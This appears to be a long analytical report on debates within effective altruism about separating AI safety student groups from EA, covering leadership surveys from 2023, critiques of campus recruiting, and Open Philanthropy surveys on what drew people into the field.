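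However, EA groups did not always live up to their ideals. The Columbia organiser was leaving partly because of how such groups presented AI. MacAskill replied that he had felt social pressure to hold particular views, including high estimates of AI risk, and that he saw why this pressure would be worse in local groups. An organiser can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

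Jaime Sevilla, who directs the AI research group Epoch, told Koehler that people could easily talk about EA in general and fool themselves into thinking they were doing good, while work on a specific problem would show them when they were wrong. His point is a good one, but it applies best where results come fairly quickly, as in testing malaria nets. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may never find out whether their work helped.

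### Staying in the work, and moving between causes

EA may also help people trained in AI safety to turn down jobs making AI systems more powerful, which often pay far more. Milena Canzler, replying to Gledhill, said that people who had already chosen an important career needed friends with similar values, especially if their employers rewarded something else. Gledhill agreed that this was a benefit. He had suggested that EA groups hold fewer socials and more discussions, but he worried that groups might go too far and stop making people feel they had permission to take unusual ideas seriously.

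McCurdy thought AI safety groups might be more likely than EA groups to produce people who went on to make AI more powerful. She was not very worried, because AI companies already had little trouble hiring, so one more researcher would rarely matter unless exceptionally good. Nobody in the debate compared how long recruits from the two kinds of group stayed in safety work. Some people in EA did join AI companies, as Geoffrey Miller later complained to 80,000 Hours. Canzler's argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

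Miller wanted AI safety and EA's other causes to overlap more. He was writing an essay on what AGI might mean for animals, a subject he thought AI safety researchers had neglected because they considered only human interests. He also thought people in global health could answer those who wanted to build AGI quickly to end poverty and disease. Koehler gave the example of how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. A specialist in either subject could easily miss that question, but people who share conferences and friends are more likely to notice it.

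Gledhill thought AI safety would benefit from having more members from outside EA. In his view, EA members trusted one another too readily and were slow to take outsiders' ideas seriously, and both habits would weaken if EA members were a large minority of the field instead of an overwhelming majority. Separating AI safety from EA need not end contact between causes. One commenter expected many AI safety people to keep coming to EA conferences, and they have.

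### If AI turns out to be the wrong bet

MacAskill, who wanted AI safety to leave EA, also gave the clearest list of reasons for keeping a general EA movement. AI progress might slow down, AI safety might attract so much attention that extra people would make little difference, or the case for working on it might prove wrong in important ways. In any of these cases, EA could help its members move to something else, provided it had not already become an AI movement.

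In a July 2023 reply to Koehler, he had tied the choice to timelines. He thought a movement devoted to AI safety looked better if AI was likely to transform the world within ten years. If that was more than 30 years away, he thought EA looked better, because its members could change direction as they learned more and its recruits would have time to recruit others. He thought AI might well arrive soon but gave substantial weight to long timelines. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that even "weakly general" AI would come after 2050.

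MacAskill thought this strengthened the case for EA groups at universities. He argued that an 18-year-old would usually need at least five years to become useful in AI safety, and so would miss half of a critical decade. Kairos's later estimates suggest that the best students need less time, although MacAskill had excluded truly exceptional people from his claim.

Ben West, then at CEA, questioned the idea that EA's flexibility was worth more if AI came slowly. He gave the example of AI systems becoming sentient. If society had one year to decide how to treat them, EA could ask people to drop what they were doing and work on the problem. If society had a hundred years, an ordinary academic field would probably develop without EA's help. The example is extreme, but it shows that a person can expect AGI soon and still want a general movement.

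Koehler added that members of a shared community often remain open to changing causes, so a better argument for another cause can still persuade them. If each cause recruits separately, its members have jobs and friends in one field and less reason to listen to arguments from another. How people are first divided between causes then matters much more, and mistakes last longer. I think this is the strongest argument for keeping some general EA groups, because it holds even for someone who thinks AI is probably the most important problem today.

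### What EA stood to lose

EA could also have lost money and organisers if AI safety had separated from it. Canzler asked why anyone would keep paying for general EA groups if their main purpose was to find recruits for AI safety. A commenter elsewhere pointed out that AI safety also depended on EA, since much of its money came from donors who gave because of EA's ideas.

EA groups had already replaced nearly all the university groups for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and McCurdy thought AI safety groups might replace EA groups in the same way, without anyone intending it. Gledhill thought both kinds of group needed excellent organisers, and that if all the best ones chose the same kind, the other would become irrelevant or disappear.

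That worry had some basis. In late 2024, McCurdy defended groups based on EA's principles in a talk at EA Global in Boston, *Rekindling the Fire*. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in its description of the talk that many talented people hesitated to take such jobs because they saw them as low-status or risky for their careers.

But keeping AI safety inside EA could drive away other members. One of Barnes's readers had met people at EA Global who worked on global health, had many other places to go, and were no longer sure that the conference was for them. Another reader, Nick Laing, asked the organisers of the 2023 Boston conference whether it would be worth attending for someone interested only in global health. The organisers expected about 10 per cent of attendees and 15 per cent of the content to focus on it. Laing thought that was enough, but said he would have been doubtful with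 half as many attendees focused on global health.

### The surveys of 2023

Senior people in EA had been discussing the same choice privately. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited seven people from his own organisation, CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford to a working group, which met twice. *Update on cause area focus working group* (Stern, 2023) reports that the members then rated how far EA should move its outreach from the EA name to particular causes, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant no change. Most answered between 6 and 8, and one answered 3.

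They wanted to keep funding EA organisers and using the term "effective altruism". They rated the damage from FTX and related events at 4.5 on average, where 5 was moderate and 10 catastrophic. Six of the eight also thought that a significant part of EA outreach problematically understated how much concern about existential risk lay behind it. Their answer suggests that separate AI safety groups help students know what they are joining, a benefit that has little to do with reputation.

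Critics noticed that the working group had nobody from animal welfare. A New York organiser thought it also needed people who ran local groups. The organiser feared that funders would let established groups decline and pay for new ones to do work the old groups could have done.

CEA then surveyed a larger group. That August, it sent a survey to 45 of the people invited to its September Meta Coordination Forum, and 41 replied. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (Thomson, Dalton and michel, 2023) described the invitation-only event, which about 40 people attended, as a way to help the people who ran EA's main organisations improve their plans. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

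| Statement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Most EA outreach should include discussion of AI safety | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas and assumptions | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| EA should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.7 | 1.4 |
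| AI safety should adopt some EA principles as a core part of the field | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Conferences on particular causes should replace all three EA Globals | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The leaders wanted AI safety groups to stop teaching EA but did not want EA groups to stop teaching AI safety. This differs from MacAskill's proposal, because a student who joined an EA group would still hear a great deal about AI. The leaders also thought that 47 per cent of EA's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI, more than three times the share they would give to helping people alive today through work such as global health. In the comments, however, three people worried that EA was moving too far towards AI safety, and one did not want people to use AI safety to escape EA's history, including FTX.

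The survey is good evidence of what the people running EA thought, but weaker evidence of whether they were right. Those invited included Jeyapragasan, Koehler, MacAskill and several members of Berger's group, so the results partly recount the views of people who had already made the arguments. Many of those invited also took advice from the same funder, and respondents answered quickly.

CEA also asked 54 AI safety experts about the field's needs and its ideal relationship to EA. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) records that 19 replied, or about 35 per cent, compared with 91 per cent of the leaders. Such a small group could easily have left out people who wanted nothing to do with EA, since they had the least reason to fill in a survey from CEA.

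The third survey was open to anyone who saw one post on the EA Forum, and 36 people answered. Michel, one of the organisers, thought they were probably not representative of EA. Their average answer on whether to focus on particular fields instead of EA was neutral, at 4.1, a little below the leaders' 4.7. When asked how EA should change as AI safety grew, seven wanted EA and AI safety to remain distinct, and four wanted separate institutions, such as an AI safety version of CEA. Five feared that a close link with EA would make the public more suspicious of AI safety.

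One person warned that separate movements can quarrel even when they work on the same problem, as in animal welfare, where advocates inside and outside EA had come to distrust one another. Another suggested that once governments took AI risk seriously, EA should work on the parts of the problem that everyone else ignored. MacAskill proposed something similar for the whole movement two years later.

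### What happened in practice

Campus AI safety organisers soon wanted more distance than the leaders had asked for. At the August 2024 workshop, they voted 9 to 3.5 against groups holding joint socials or working sessions with their university's EA club. But they all favoured working with general AI clubs, and they voted 8 to 0.5 for working with AI ethics clubs.

Some feared that students interested in AI safety would stay away if they associated it with EA, and that students interested in EA could likewise be put off by AI safety. Others worried about EA's reputation. But organisers did not agree that AI safety groups should distance themselves from EA, and some pointed out that the two could help each other, especially where the same people ran both. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events but no regular ones. The vote therefore shows that organisers wanted their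 groups to socialise separately, but not that they were hostile to EA.

By 2026 AI safety had its own training programmes and career events. Posts on the EA Forum that summer described an AI safety career fair in San Francisco and Lateral, a new workshop for experienced professionals moving into the field. Ten years earlier, such people would probably have gone to EA Global. They can now build a career in AI safety without attending an EA event, much as Barnes and Plant had hoped.

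Yet EA did not become more separate from AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) describes "a tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The author had recently spoken at an EA retreat where few people showed much interest in charity. One attendee asked whether any charities worked. In the original version, the author says almost all the rest of the retreat was about technical AI safety or AI policy.

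Some people who changed their own focus to AI still want EA to survive. Several months after 80,000 Hours made AI its focus, Koehler argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) that the organization's website should keep teaching ideas from EA and openly encourage readers to join the movement.

The result is close to what the leaders preferred in 2023. AI safety groups can leave out EA, while EA still gives AI a great deal of attention. This has worked well for students who want to work on AI and do not care about EA, but less well for some older members who took EA's advice a decade ago and built careers in other causes. One of them wrote that many such people agree that AI is the most important issue of the time, but have doctorates, jobs and professional contacts elsewhere and do not plan to start again. Taking part in EA now helps them with their work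 less than it used to.

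## What were the objections to recruiting students for AI safety?

Most people who argued about the EA name agreed that more students should go into AI safety. Other critics objected to the recruiting itself. They said that it pressured students, that students would take too long to become useful, that many would end up helping AI companies, and that the field drew on too few kinds of people.

### Pressure and poor reasoning

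In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the former president of Columbia's EA group described how he came to believe in AI safety. Three months after joining, he went to San Francisco, with his travel paid, for EA Global and a retreat for longtermist organisers. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who put AI safety first. After several months and some reading of EA's critics, he decided that he had never had good reasons for this view.

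He blamed the way retreats work. Participants spend several days in conversation and have no time to look up counterarguments, and newcomers who want to belong keep their doubts to themselves. Back on campus, only people who doubted AI safety had to defend their view.

He had then treated new members in much the same way. At the end of a course he taught, two of the five participants named AI safety as the most pressing problem, though neither had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the other three. A few years of this would fill a group with people who prioritise AI safety, even if no facilitator changed anyone's mind.

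His evidence was his own experience and conversations with organisers at other selective universities. One of them replied that they had been through something "almost identical". They had left a club because its members would not discuss criticisms of AI safety, and were sure that CEA would have offered them funding if they had lied about their priorities. Other readers disagreed with him. One thought two students out of five was poor evidence of groupthink. Another pointed out that nobody expects students to study climate science before they decide that climate change matters most. That is a fair objection, and a better test would be whether the two students could explain the argument in their own words.

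McCurdy of CEA shared the worry about reasoning, and said CEA most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments for them. Interviewers tested this understanding by raising several counterarguments. She defended retreats, saying that students seldom set aside time to think about what they want to do and that meeting people who have changed careers makes doing so seem possible. But she had found her own first retreats intense, had often felt out of place, and was glad to have friends elsewhere who would argue with her.

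The Columbia organiser also called his pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the job more seriously. A commenter worried that if organisers expect more money for promoting AI safety, some may come to believe in it simply because promoting a view they don't hold is uncomfortable. Open Philanthropy removed much of this incentive when it stopped paying undergraduate organisers at the end of 2024.

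The Washington Post also drew attention to the money in a July 2023 report on campus AI safety groups, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The Post reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI, and that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses.

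Open Philanthropy replied on the EA Forum that the half a billion dollars was its total spending on AI over eight years, counting its EA and existential risk grants. Less than 5 per cent, or under $25 million, had gone to groups, courses and other student activities. The $80,000 was for a student who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city. Open Philanthropy gave one group's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for software and $3,000 for a retreat. The newspaper's figures were therefore accurate but gave a misleading picture of an ordinary club. Open Philanthropy did not say what it paid the average organiser, which would have been better evidence than one group's budget.

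The report's details about Stanford are more troubling than the sums. Mukobi's plan for the AI safety group there said it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some academics thought the field disreputable. Avoiding these professors may have protected the group's reputation, but it also made members less likely to meet experts who disagreed with them. Paul Edwards, who co-taught Stanford's course on human extinction, said that people writing on the online forums treated comments as peer review and revised their work in response, while academics had no part in it.

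*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post from August 2023, warned that AI safety groups could repeat the EA groups' mistakes. Many organisers were not experts in machine learning, and they might quote a survey of researchers on the chance of catastrophe without mentioning how widely the answers varied. Participants might skim the readings and leave confused but believing the conclusion. The post suggested reading during meetings, having someone summarise each argument before discussing it, and checking that participants could argue both sides. It also advised organisers to stop trying to persuade people and to help those already motivated.

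AI safety groups avoid one of the faults at Columbia, because their members know from the start what the group is about. EA groups sometimes recruited people with talk of charity and then steered them towards AI. Most leading AI safety groups now also do their reading during meetings, and Georgia Tech's organisers seek out professors. But the groups have kept the retreats, and a student who has doubts at one is less likely to meet anyone who thinks another problem matters more than they would be at an EA retreat.

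Research programmes face a similar problem, because a beginner may adopt a mentor's opinions. Kidd (2023) said in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* that scholars had to write a plan a month into the programme, explaining which danger their project addressed and how the work would help. MATS also housed people with different mentors together so that they would argue. Several scholars had switched mentors when their interests changed, which suggests that at least some were thinking for themselves.

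### Whether students can become useful in time

MacAskill thought an 18-year-old usually needs at least five years to become useful in AI safety. If so, recruiting students would achieve little once AGI was less than five years away. Kairos initially shared this worry and considered moving much of its effort away from young people. It became keener on them after lowering its estimate of how long the best participants need to become useful from 1–3 years to 5–9 months.

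The new figure covers only the participants Kairos judges most promising, because it believes a few people will do far more good than the rest. These are the top 10 per cent of about 500 people in a SPAR round and the top 30 per cent of about 100 Pathfinder organisers. Together they would be around 80 of 600 people, and Kairos has published no estimate for the other 520.

Kairos also does not say exactly what it counts as useful work. It attributes the change mainly to people's greater sense of urgency, which makes them start sooner but not necessarily learn faster. If Kairos judges people promising partly because they move quickly, the estimate will also look better than it should. The best answer to this objection also makes the Columbia organiser's worry more serious, because a student who changes career within months has less time to reconsider what they heard at a retreat.

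The length of time also depends on when one starts counting. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes the career of Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He began AI safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo, about a year after his first research and around eight years after he received the book.

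Bergal thought short timelines counted against work with schoolchildren but not against most other recruiting, because she had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year. One reader disagreed, expecting AI to outperform even the best human experts around 2028. The reader guessed that half the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. On that view, money spent on beginners would do more good elsewhere.

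Another commenter replied that very little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research, and that more comes from helping others understand the situation and decide what to do about it. The sceptic conceded that the objection was much weaker for policy and communications, but thought that newcomers who could not help with research would struggle to find mentors, who would gain nothing from working with them. If the sceptic is right, student groups should put more effort into their policy courses. The objection applies less to programmes for older recruits, such as MATS, where only 10 per cent of scholars were undergraduates in 2023 and the typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student.

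### Feeding the AI companies

Recruiting students for AI safety may increase the number of people working on capabilities (making AI more powerful). People who learn to make AI safe also learn how to build it, and AI companies pay very well. One reader raised this objection in a comment on Bergal's essay, and another replied with made-up numbers.

If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a training programme that adds 500 to each lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1, because it increases the safety field by 50% and the capabilities field by only 5%. The commenter considered an even split of trainees very pessimistic.

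| | Capabilities | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10:1 |
| After adding 500 to each | 10,500 | 1,500 | 7:1 |

Kidd had made a similar argument in 2023. He estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar in safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did nothing important and safety had more easy problems left to solve. By 2026, a comment from MATS put the number nearer 100. Both figures are guesses from people who have reasons to guess high because they run a training programme.

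The evidence on where alumni go is better. In a survey that the commenter cited, 49 per cent of MATS alumni were working or interning in alignment or control, 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. MATS named three alumni in capabilities work, one of them on the Anthropic team that does the first and largest stage of training, but two of the three had answered too late to be counted. The 1.4 per cent therefore appears to be one person out of about 70. MATS later followed alumni over time and reported eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, compared with 35 to one in the survey.

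All of this assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends mainly on how soon very powerful AI arrives, the 500 new capabilities researchers bring it closer, and a better ratio doesn't slow them down. The new safety researchers would have to accomplish enough in the remaining time to make up for the time lost.

Safety researchers may even speed up capabilities work themselves. A commenter on the Kairos announcement imagined that progress at the current speed required one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, perhaps because companies cannot sell systems that misbehave. In the example above, 1,000 safety researchers would then keep only 9,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers fully productive. With 1,500 safety researchers, all 10,500 capabilities researchers could be fully productive. Productive capabilities work would rise by about 17 per cent, although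 the programme had increased the number of capabilities researchers by only 5 per cent.

The connection is surely looser than that, since companies hire capabilities researchers without waiting for safety staff, but it exists. Training on human feedback, which students study as a safety technique, also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Another reader of Bergal's essay added that a good deal of "safety" work only makes current systems behave well, and may not help anyone learn to control much more capable ones. If some of that work counts as capabilities research, the figures for MATS alumni are less reassuring.

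A student group organiser defended Kairos, saying that it screened applicants for a real wish to make AI go well and also trained people for policy and politics. The critic accepted that the policy programmes seemed more clearly good, but still wanted something to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse. That request is reasonable, because training programmes usually count a job on an AI company's safety team as a success and have little reason to follow up later.

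Bergal cites the careers of Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, among her evidence that recruiting does good. Someone who thinks that safety staff help such companies move faster could count the same two careers as evidence that it does harm.

One commenter went further, saying that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to build the field, and that those efforts had therefore probably been strongly harmful so far. DeepMind's history gives this some support. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute to work on advanced AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

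But that introduction to a rich man happened in about 2010, long before there were AI safety clubs for students. All three companies also existed before the clubs of 2022, so the claim is about the wider movement rather than campus recruiting.

Bergal answered that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it for the many people who worry about catastrophe. She doubted the companies had made powerful AI arrive much sooner, and thought that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. Oliver Habryka agreed that one had to count the benefits as broadly as the costs, but found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative. He distinguished work that moves people into places with incentives to build more powerful AI from work that helps others understand what is happening.

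Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the movement, so neither side can prove whether the movement sped it up. Bergal's case is stronger for the future, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for commercial reasons that a few more graduates of a safety course can do little to speed it up.

### A narrow field

Organisers have concentrated on famous universities since CEA chose its 17 focus campuses, and Kairos still plans to start more groups at top universities. Six of the nine people whose careers Bergal describes had ties to student groups at Harvard, Stanford, Oxford or Cambridge. The field therefore draws heavily on people who attended similar universities, read the same few books and often know one another.

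Demographic figures exist for EA, but they are weak evidence about AI safety groups in particular. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that 68.8 per cent of respondents to EA's 2024 survey were men and 75 per cent were white, with an average age of 32.4. About 70 per cent leaned left. Forlini notes that this makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist. AI safety groups might well have a different mix, since they attract many computer science students and do not ask anyone to share EA's moral views.

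A narrow outlook is probably the more serious problem. Campos and Schiff report criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture" and trace it partly to the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. People who learned about AI from the same sources can easily make the same mistakes, and they may overlook problems that others consider urgent. Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told the Washington Post that the movement had "hijacked" the conversation. She and other critics wanted more attention to existing harms, such as biased mortgage decisions and companies using artists' work without paying for it.

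Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that present and future harms both arise because AI systems do not behave as their makers intend. Open Philanthropy added that worrying about a large future rise in sea level does not distract people from today's storms. Levine's argument fits bias fairly well, since developers often do not want it, but it does not fit the artists' complaint, because the companies used their work on purpose. Still, the two camps share some aims, including independent audits of AI systems, and campus organisers strongly favoured working with AI ethics clubs when they voted in 2024.

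The practical case for starting with the best-known universities is that they have many strong technical students, mentors are scarce, and a few excellent researchers may achieve more than many average ones. But these are reasons to look for ability, which is not confined to famous universities. The Georgia Tech group sent more than 15 members into fellowships and jobs in one year, and Ryan Kidd came from the University of Queensland to lead MATS. Remote programmes such as SPAR can also accept people whose universities have no group.

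Efforts to keep recruits out of capabilities work have probably made the field narrower. MATS wanted people who cared about catastrophic risk, so in 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety messaging channels and on websites that EA members read. Most of its scholars came from those communities. It also required knowledge equivalent to the Cambridge course. These filters make scholars less likely to leave for a capabilities team, but they also keep out capable people who have never met anyone in AI safety.

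Organisers are now looking for more kinds of people. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field had a greater shortage of generalists, who can run projects and organisations, than of researchers, and is planning workshops for people in mid-career. One reader of Bergal's essay had met dozens of people who felt pressure to move into AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should do so. Another replied that AI safety also needed managers, recruiters and writers, and added that two doctors they knew from public health were doing excellent work in it. Such recruits would bring different experience, but Bergal's list of projects she would like to see still includes workshops for "elite audiences" such as policymakers, journalists and academics.

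Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database in which training programmes can recommend their participants to employers. Participants can see their entries and leave at any time. The database could help people without friends in the field get noticed. But if a few programmes supply most of the recommendations, employers will depend even more on those programmes' judgement of who is promising.

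## What do people in the field say brought them there?

Organisers and their critics both assumed that groups, courses and conferences change people's careers. The best evidence for this comes from two Open Philanthropy surveys, in 2020 and 2023, which asked people whose work it valued how they had come to do it. Respondents to both surveys often credited university groups, though neither survey sampled the AI safety workforce as a whole.

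### The people Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire to 242 people, and 217 completed it. That is a very high response rate for a form that probably took most people about three hours, although each respondent received $200 for themselves or a charity. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity, community building and related fields suggested most of the names. They looked for people who did or wanted to do longtermist work and whose careers seemed especially valuable. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field.

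The advisers were also asked for people who had come to their attention since about mid-2017. Respondents had to know EA or related ideas well enough, or have a close enough tie to someone in the community, that the questions would not seem strange. A machine learning professor who had taken up AI safety without meeting anyone from EA would probably not have received an invitation. The survey therefore cannot show what share of AI safety researchers came from EA.

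Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) that 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one. They were much more involved in EA than the people who took that year's general EA Survey. Many worked on AI or planned to, but others had chosen biosecurity, global priorities research or EA community building, and the main results combine all these groups.

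Half of the respondents who gave an age had heard of EA or related ideas by age 20, and the median year of first hearing about them was 2015. Open Philanthropy found that a friend, relative or other personal contact seemed to have played a part in only 36 per cent of these first encounters. Nobody had introduced more than two of the 217 respondents.

### How answers became shares of "impact"

The survey asked what had increased the good that respondents expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. It began without suggesting any organisations. Respondents thought back over their lives since their teens, listed whatever seemed important, and chose the four factors that had helped most. The 867 answers included EA organisations and books, but also medical school and supportive families.

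The survey then showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works, groups and forums connected with EA, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave one point to an influence that had helped slightly, three to one that had helped, and ten to one that had helped a lot. Hindrances counted as minus one, minus three or minus ten. Each respondent could choose "helped a lot" only three times.

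Suppose three students rate the same group. One says it helped a lot (10 points), one says it helped (3 points), and one says it slightly hindered (−1 point), so the group gets 12 points. If all the influences together have 240 points, the group's share of the "impact" is 5 per cent.

Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version, which multiplied each person's points by the advisers' best guess at the value of that person's career. If the first student had a weight of five and the other two a weight of one, the group would get 50 + 3 − 1 = 52 points, and Open Philanthropy would divide this by a weighted total. Weighting favours whatever helped the people the advisers rated highly. OpenAI, for example, did much better in the weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

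Points were one of four measures. The other three counted how often respondents chose an influence as one of their four factors, how often they mentioned it anywhere in their unprompted answers, and how often they named it among the three most helpful items on the list. Rose thought all four had flaws and recommended giving them about equal weight.

The shares of impact therefore show how respondents divided credit, usually among items that Open Philanthropy had chosen in advance. When respondents could name anything, only 45 to 50 per cent of their answers clearly concerned EA or related ideas, even under Open Philanthropy's broad definition, which included work on catastrophic risks and parts of the rationalist community. The shares based on the list leave out the remaining answers.

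### What the 2020 answers showed

| Influence | Share of credit among listed influences | Share when conversations with particular people also count |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Books, blogs and other works | 20–30% | About 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | About 10% |
| Particular people | Not counted | About 30% |

Rose listed 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university EA groups and the Future of Humanity Institute among the influences that did well on several measures. Rose also listed the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty and animals helped to inspire EA. The highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10 per cent of the total. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought a few efforts might be more than 100 times as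 influential as the rest.

The second column of figures uses only one of the four measures, and the line between people and organisations is partly arbitrary. When someone cited an advising call with 80,000 Hours, Rose split the credit equally between the organisation and the adviser. A conversation at a conference could raise the same problem.

Respondents mentioned 66 different groups, most of them EA groups, and Rose calculated how the credit for groups divided among them.

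| Groups | Share of groups' credit | Share weighted by career value |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The last row seems to give only limited support for concentrating on a few famous universities. Local and university groups counted as one influence on the list of 34 and together had at most 10 per cent of all the points, so the groups at those four universities had at most about 5 per cent. These groups had also existed for much longer than some of the others, which began in 2016 or later.

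A fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them further into EA. This is a benefit of having groups, but it is weak evidence about what groups do for ordinary members.

MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to be among the respondents, yet groups at the four leading universities received the vast majority of the credit given to groups at top universities. Rose thought groups at MIT and Princeton might be able to achieve much more. The same figures could also mean that MIT students were entering this work without much help from a group. Only about 15 respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, too few to settle the question.

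### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Asya Bergal published some of the results in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, people early in their careers who seemed promising, and staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations in AI. They too named their four most important influences without choosing from a list.

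| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI safety course that began in Cambridge | 5 | 2% |

Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The team also funded projects such as MATS, so this does not mean that 60 per cent came through EA. The other 40 per cent named nothing the team funded, though a funded project could still have influenced them less than the things they named.

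These percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2020. In 2023, 25 per cent of respondents named university groups, but each could name four influences, so the percentages could add up to far more than 100. The 10 to 20 per cent for groups and discussion platforms in 2020 is a share of credit, which adds up to 100 across all the categories. If every respondent in 2023 named four influences, the 82 mentions of university groups made up about 6 per cent of 1,316 answers. Comparing the two years' figures therefore doesn't show whether groups became more or less important after 2020.

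The 2020 and 2023 surveys allow a rough comparison of how much conferences influenced people. In 2020, fewer than 8 per cent of respondents listed CEA among their four factors, and most of CEA's points on the other measure came from its conferences. In 2023, 12 per cent named the conferences. EA Global may have become more influential as it grew, but the two surveys asked different people, and staff had to sort the free-text answers by hand.

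80,000 Hours has since used the 60 per cent figure to argue for more recruiting. In its article on careers in field building, it reports that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field cited a specific project of this kind. 80,000 Hours receives money from the funder that ran the survey and was the second most common answer. It also describes the respondents only as people in the field, although the survey covered other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

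### How far to trust the answers

Open Philanthropy found some of the 2023 respondents through organisations that do capacity building. A training programme asked to suggest promising people will naturally think of its own alumni, who are more likely than most to credit the programme. Bergal does not give the real numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that 110 of the 329 respondents were found this way and 80 per cent of them named something the team funded. The overall figure would be 60 per cent even if only half of the other 219 did so. She says her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but she published only the uncorrected figures.

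The results also depend on how a survey asks its questions. Local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours in the weighted results when respondents to the 2020 survey could name anything, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy came 13th or 15th on the unprompted measures and first or second on the prompted ones. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's high prompted rankings, because respondents may have been crediting it for grants to other items on the list, and because it was running the survey and could see who had said what.

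The 2023 figures are more reliable in this respect because they come from the unprompted question, but respondents still knew that Open Philanthropy was asking. Some probably worked for organisations that depended on its money, and others might have hoped for a grant later. Knowing who was asking could have affected even honest answers, since a funder's survey would naturally bring to mind the things it funds.

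Even careful respondents may misjudge what influenced them. Rose examined 50 of the 2020 responses and found that about a fifth of these respondents had named one organisation, work or group among the four most important factors in their lives, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list. People can also remember correctly that a group helped them but be wrong to think they needed it. Training programmes provide little evidence on this, because none of the 17 audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* publishes a comparison group.

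Both surveys also consist mainly of success stories. If a student group inspired five future researchers and put off 50 other students, the results might include the five but would not include the 50. In 2020, negative ratings made up less than 10 per cent of the points for all but a few influences. That is encouraging about people who stayed, but the survey was very unlikely to include anyone EA had driven away completely.

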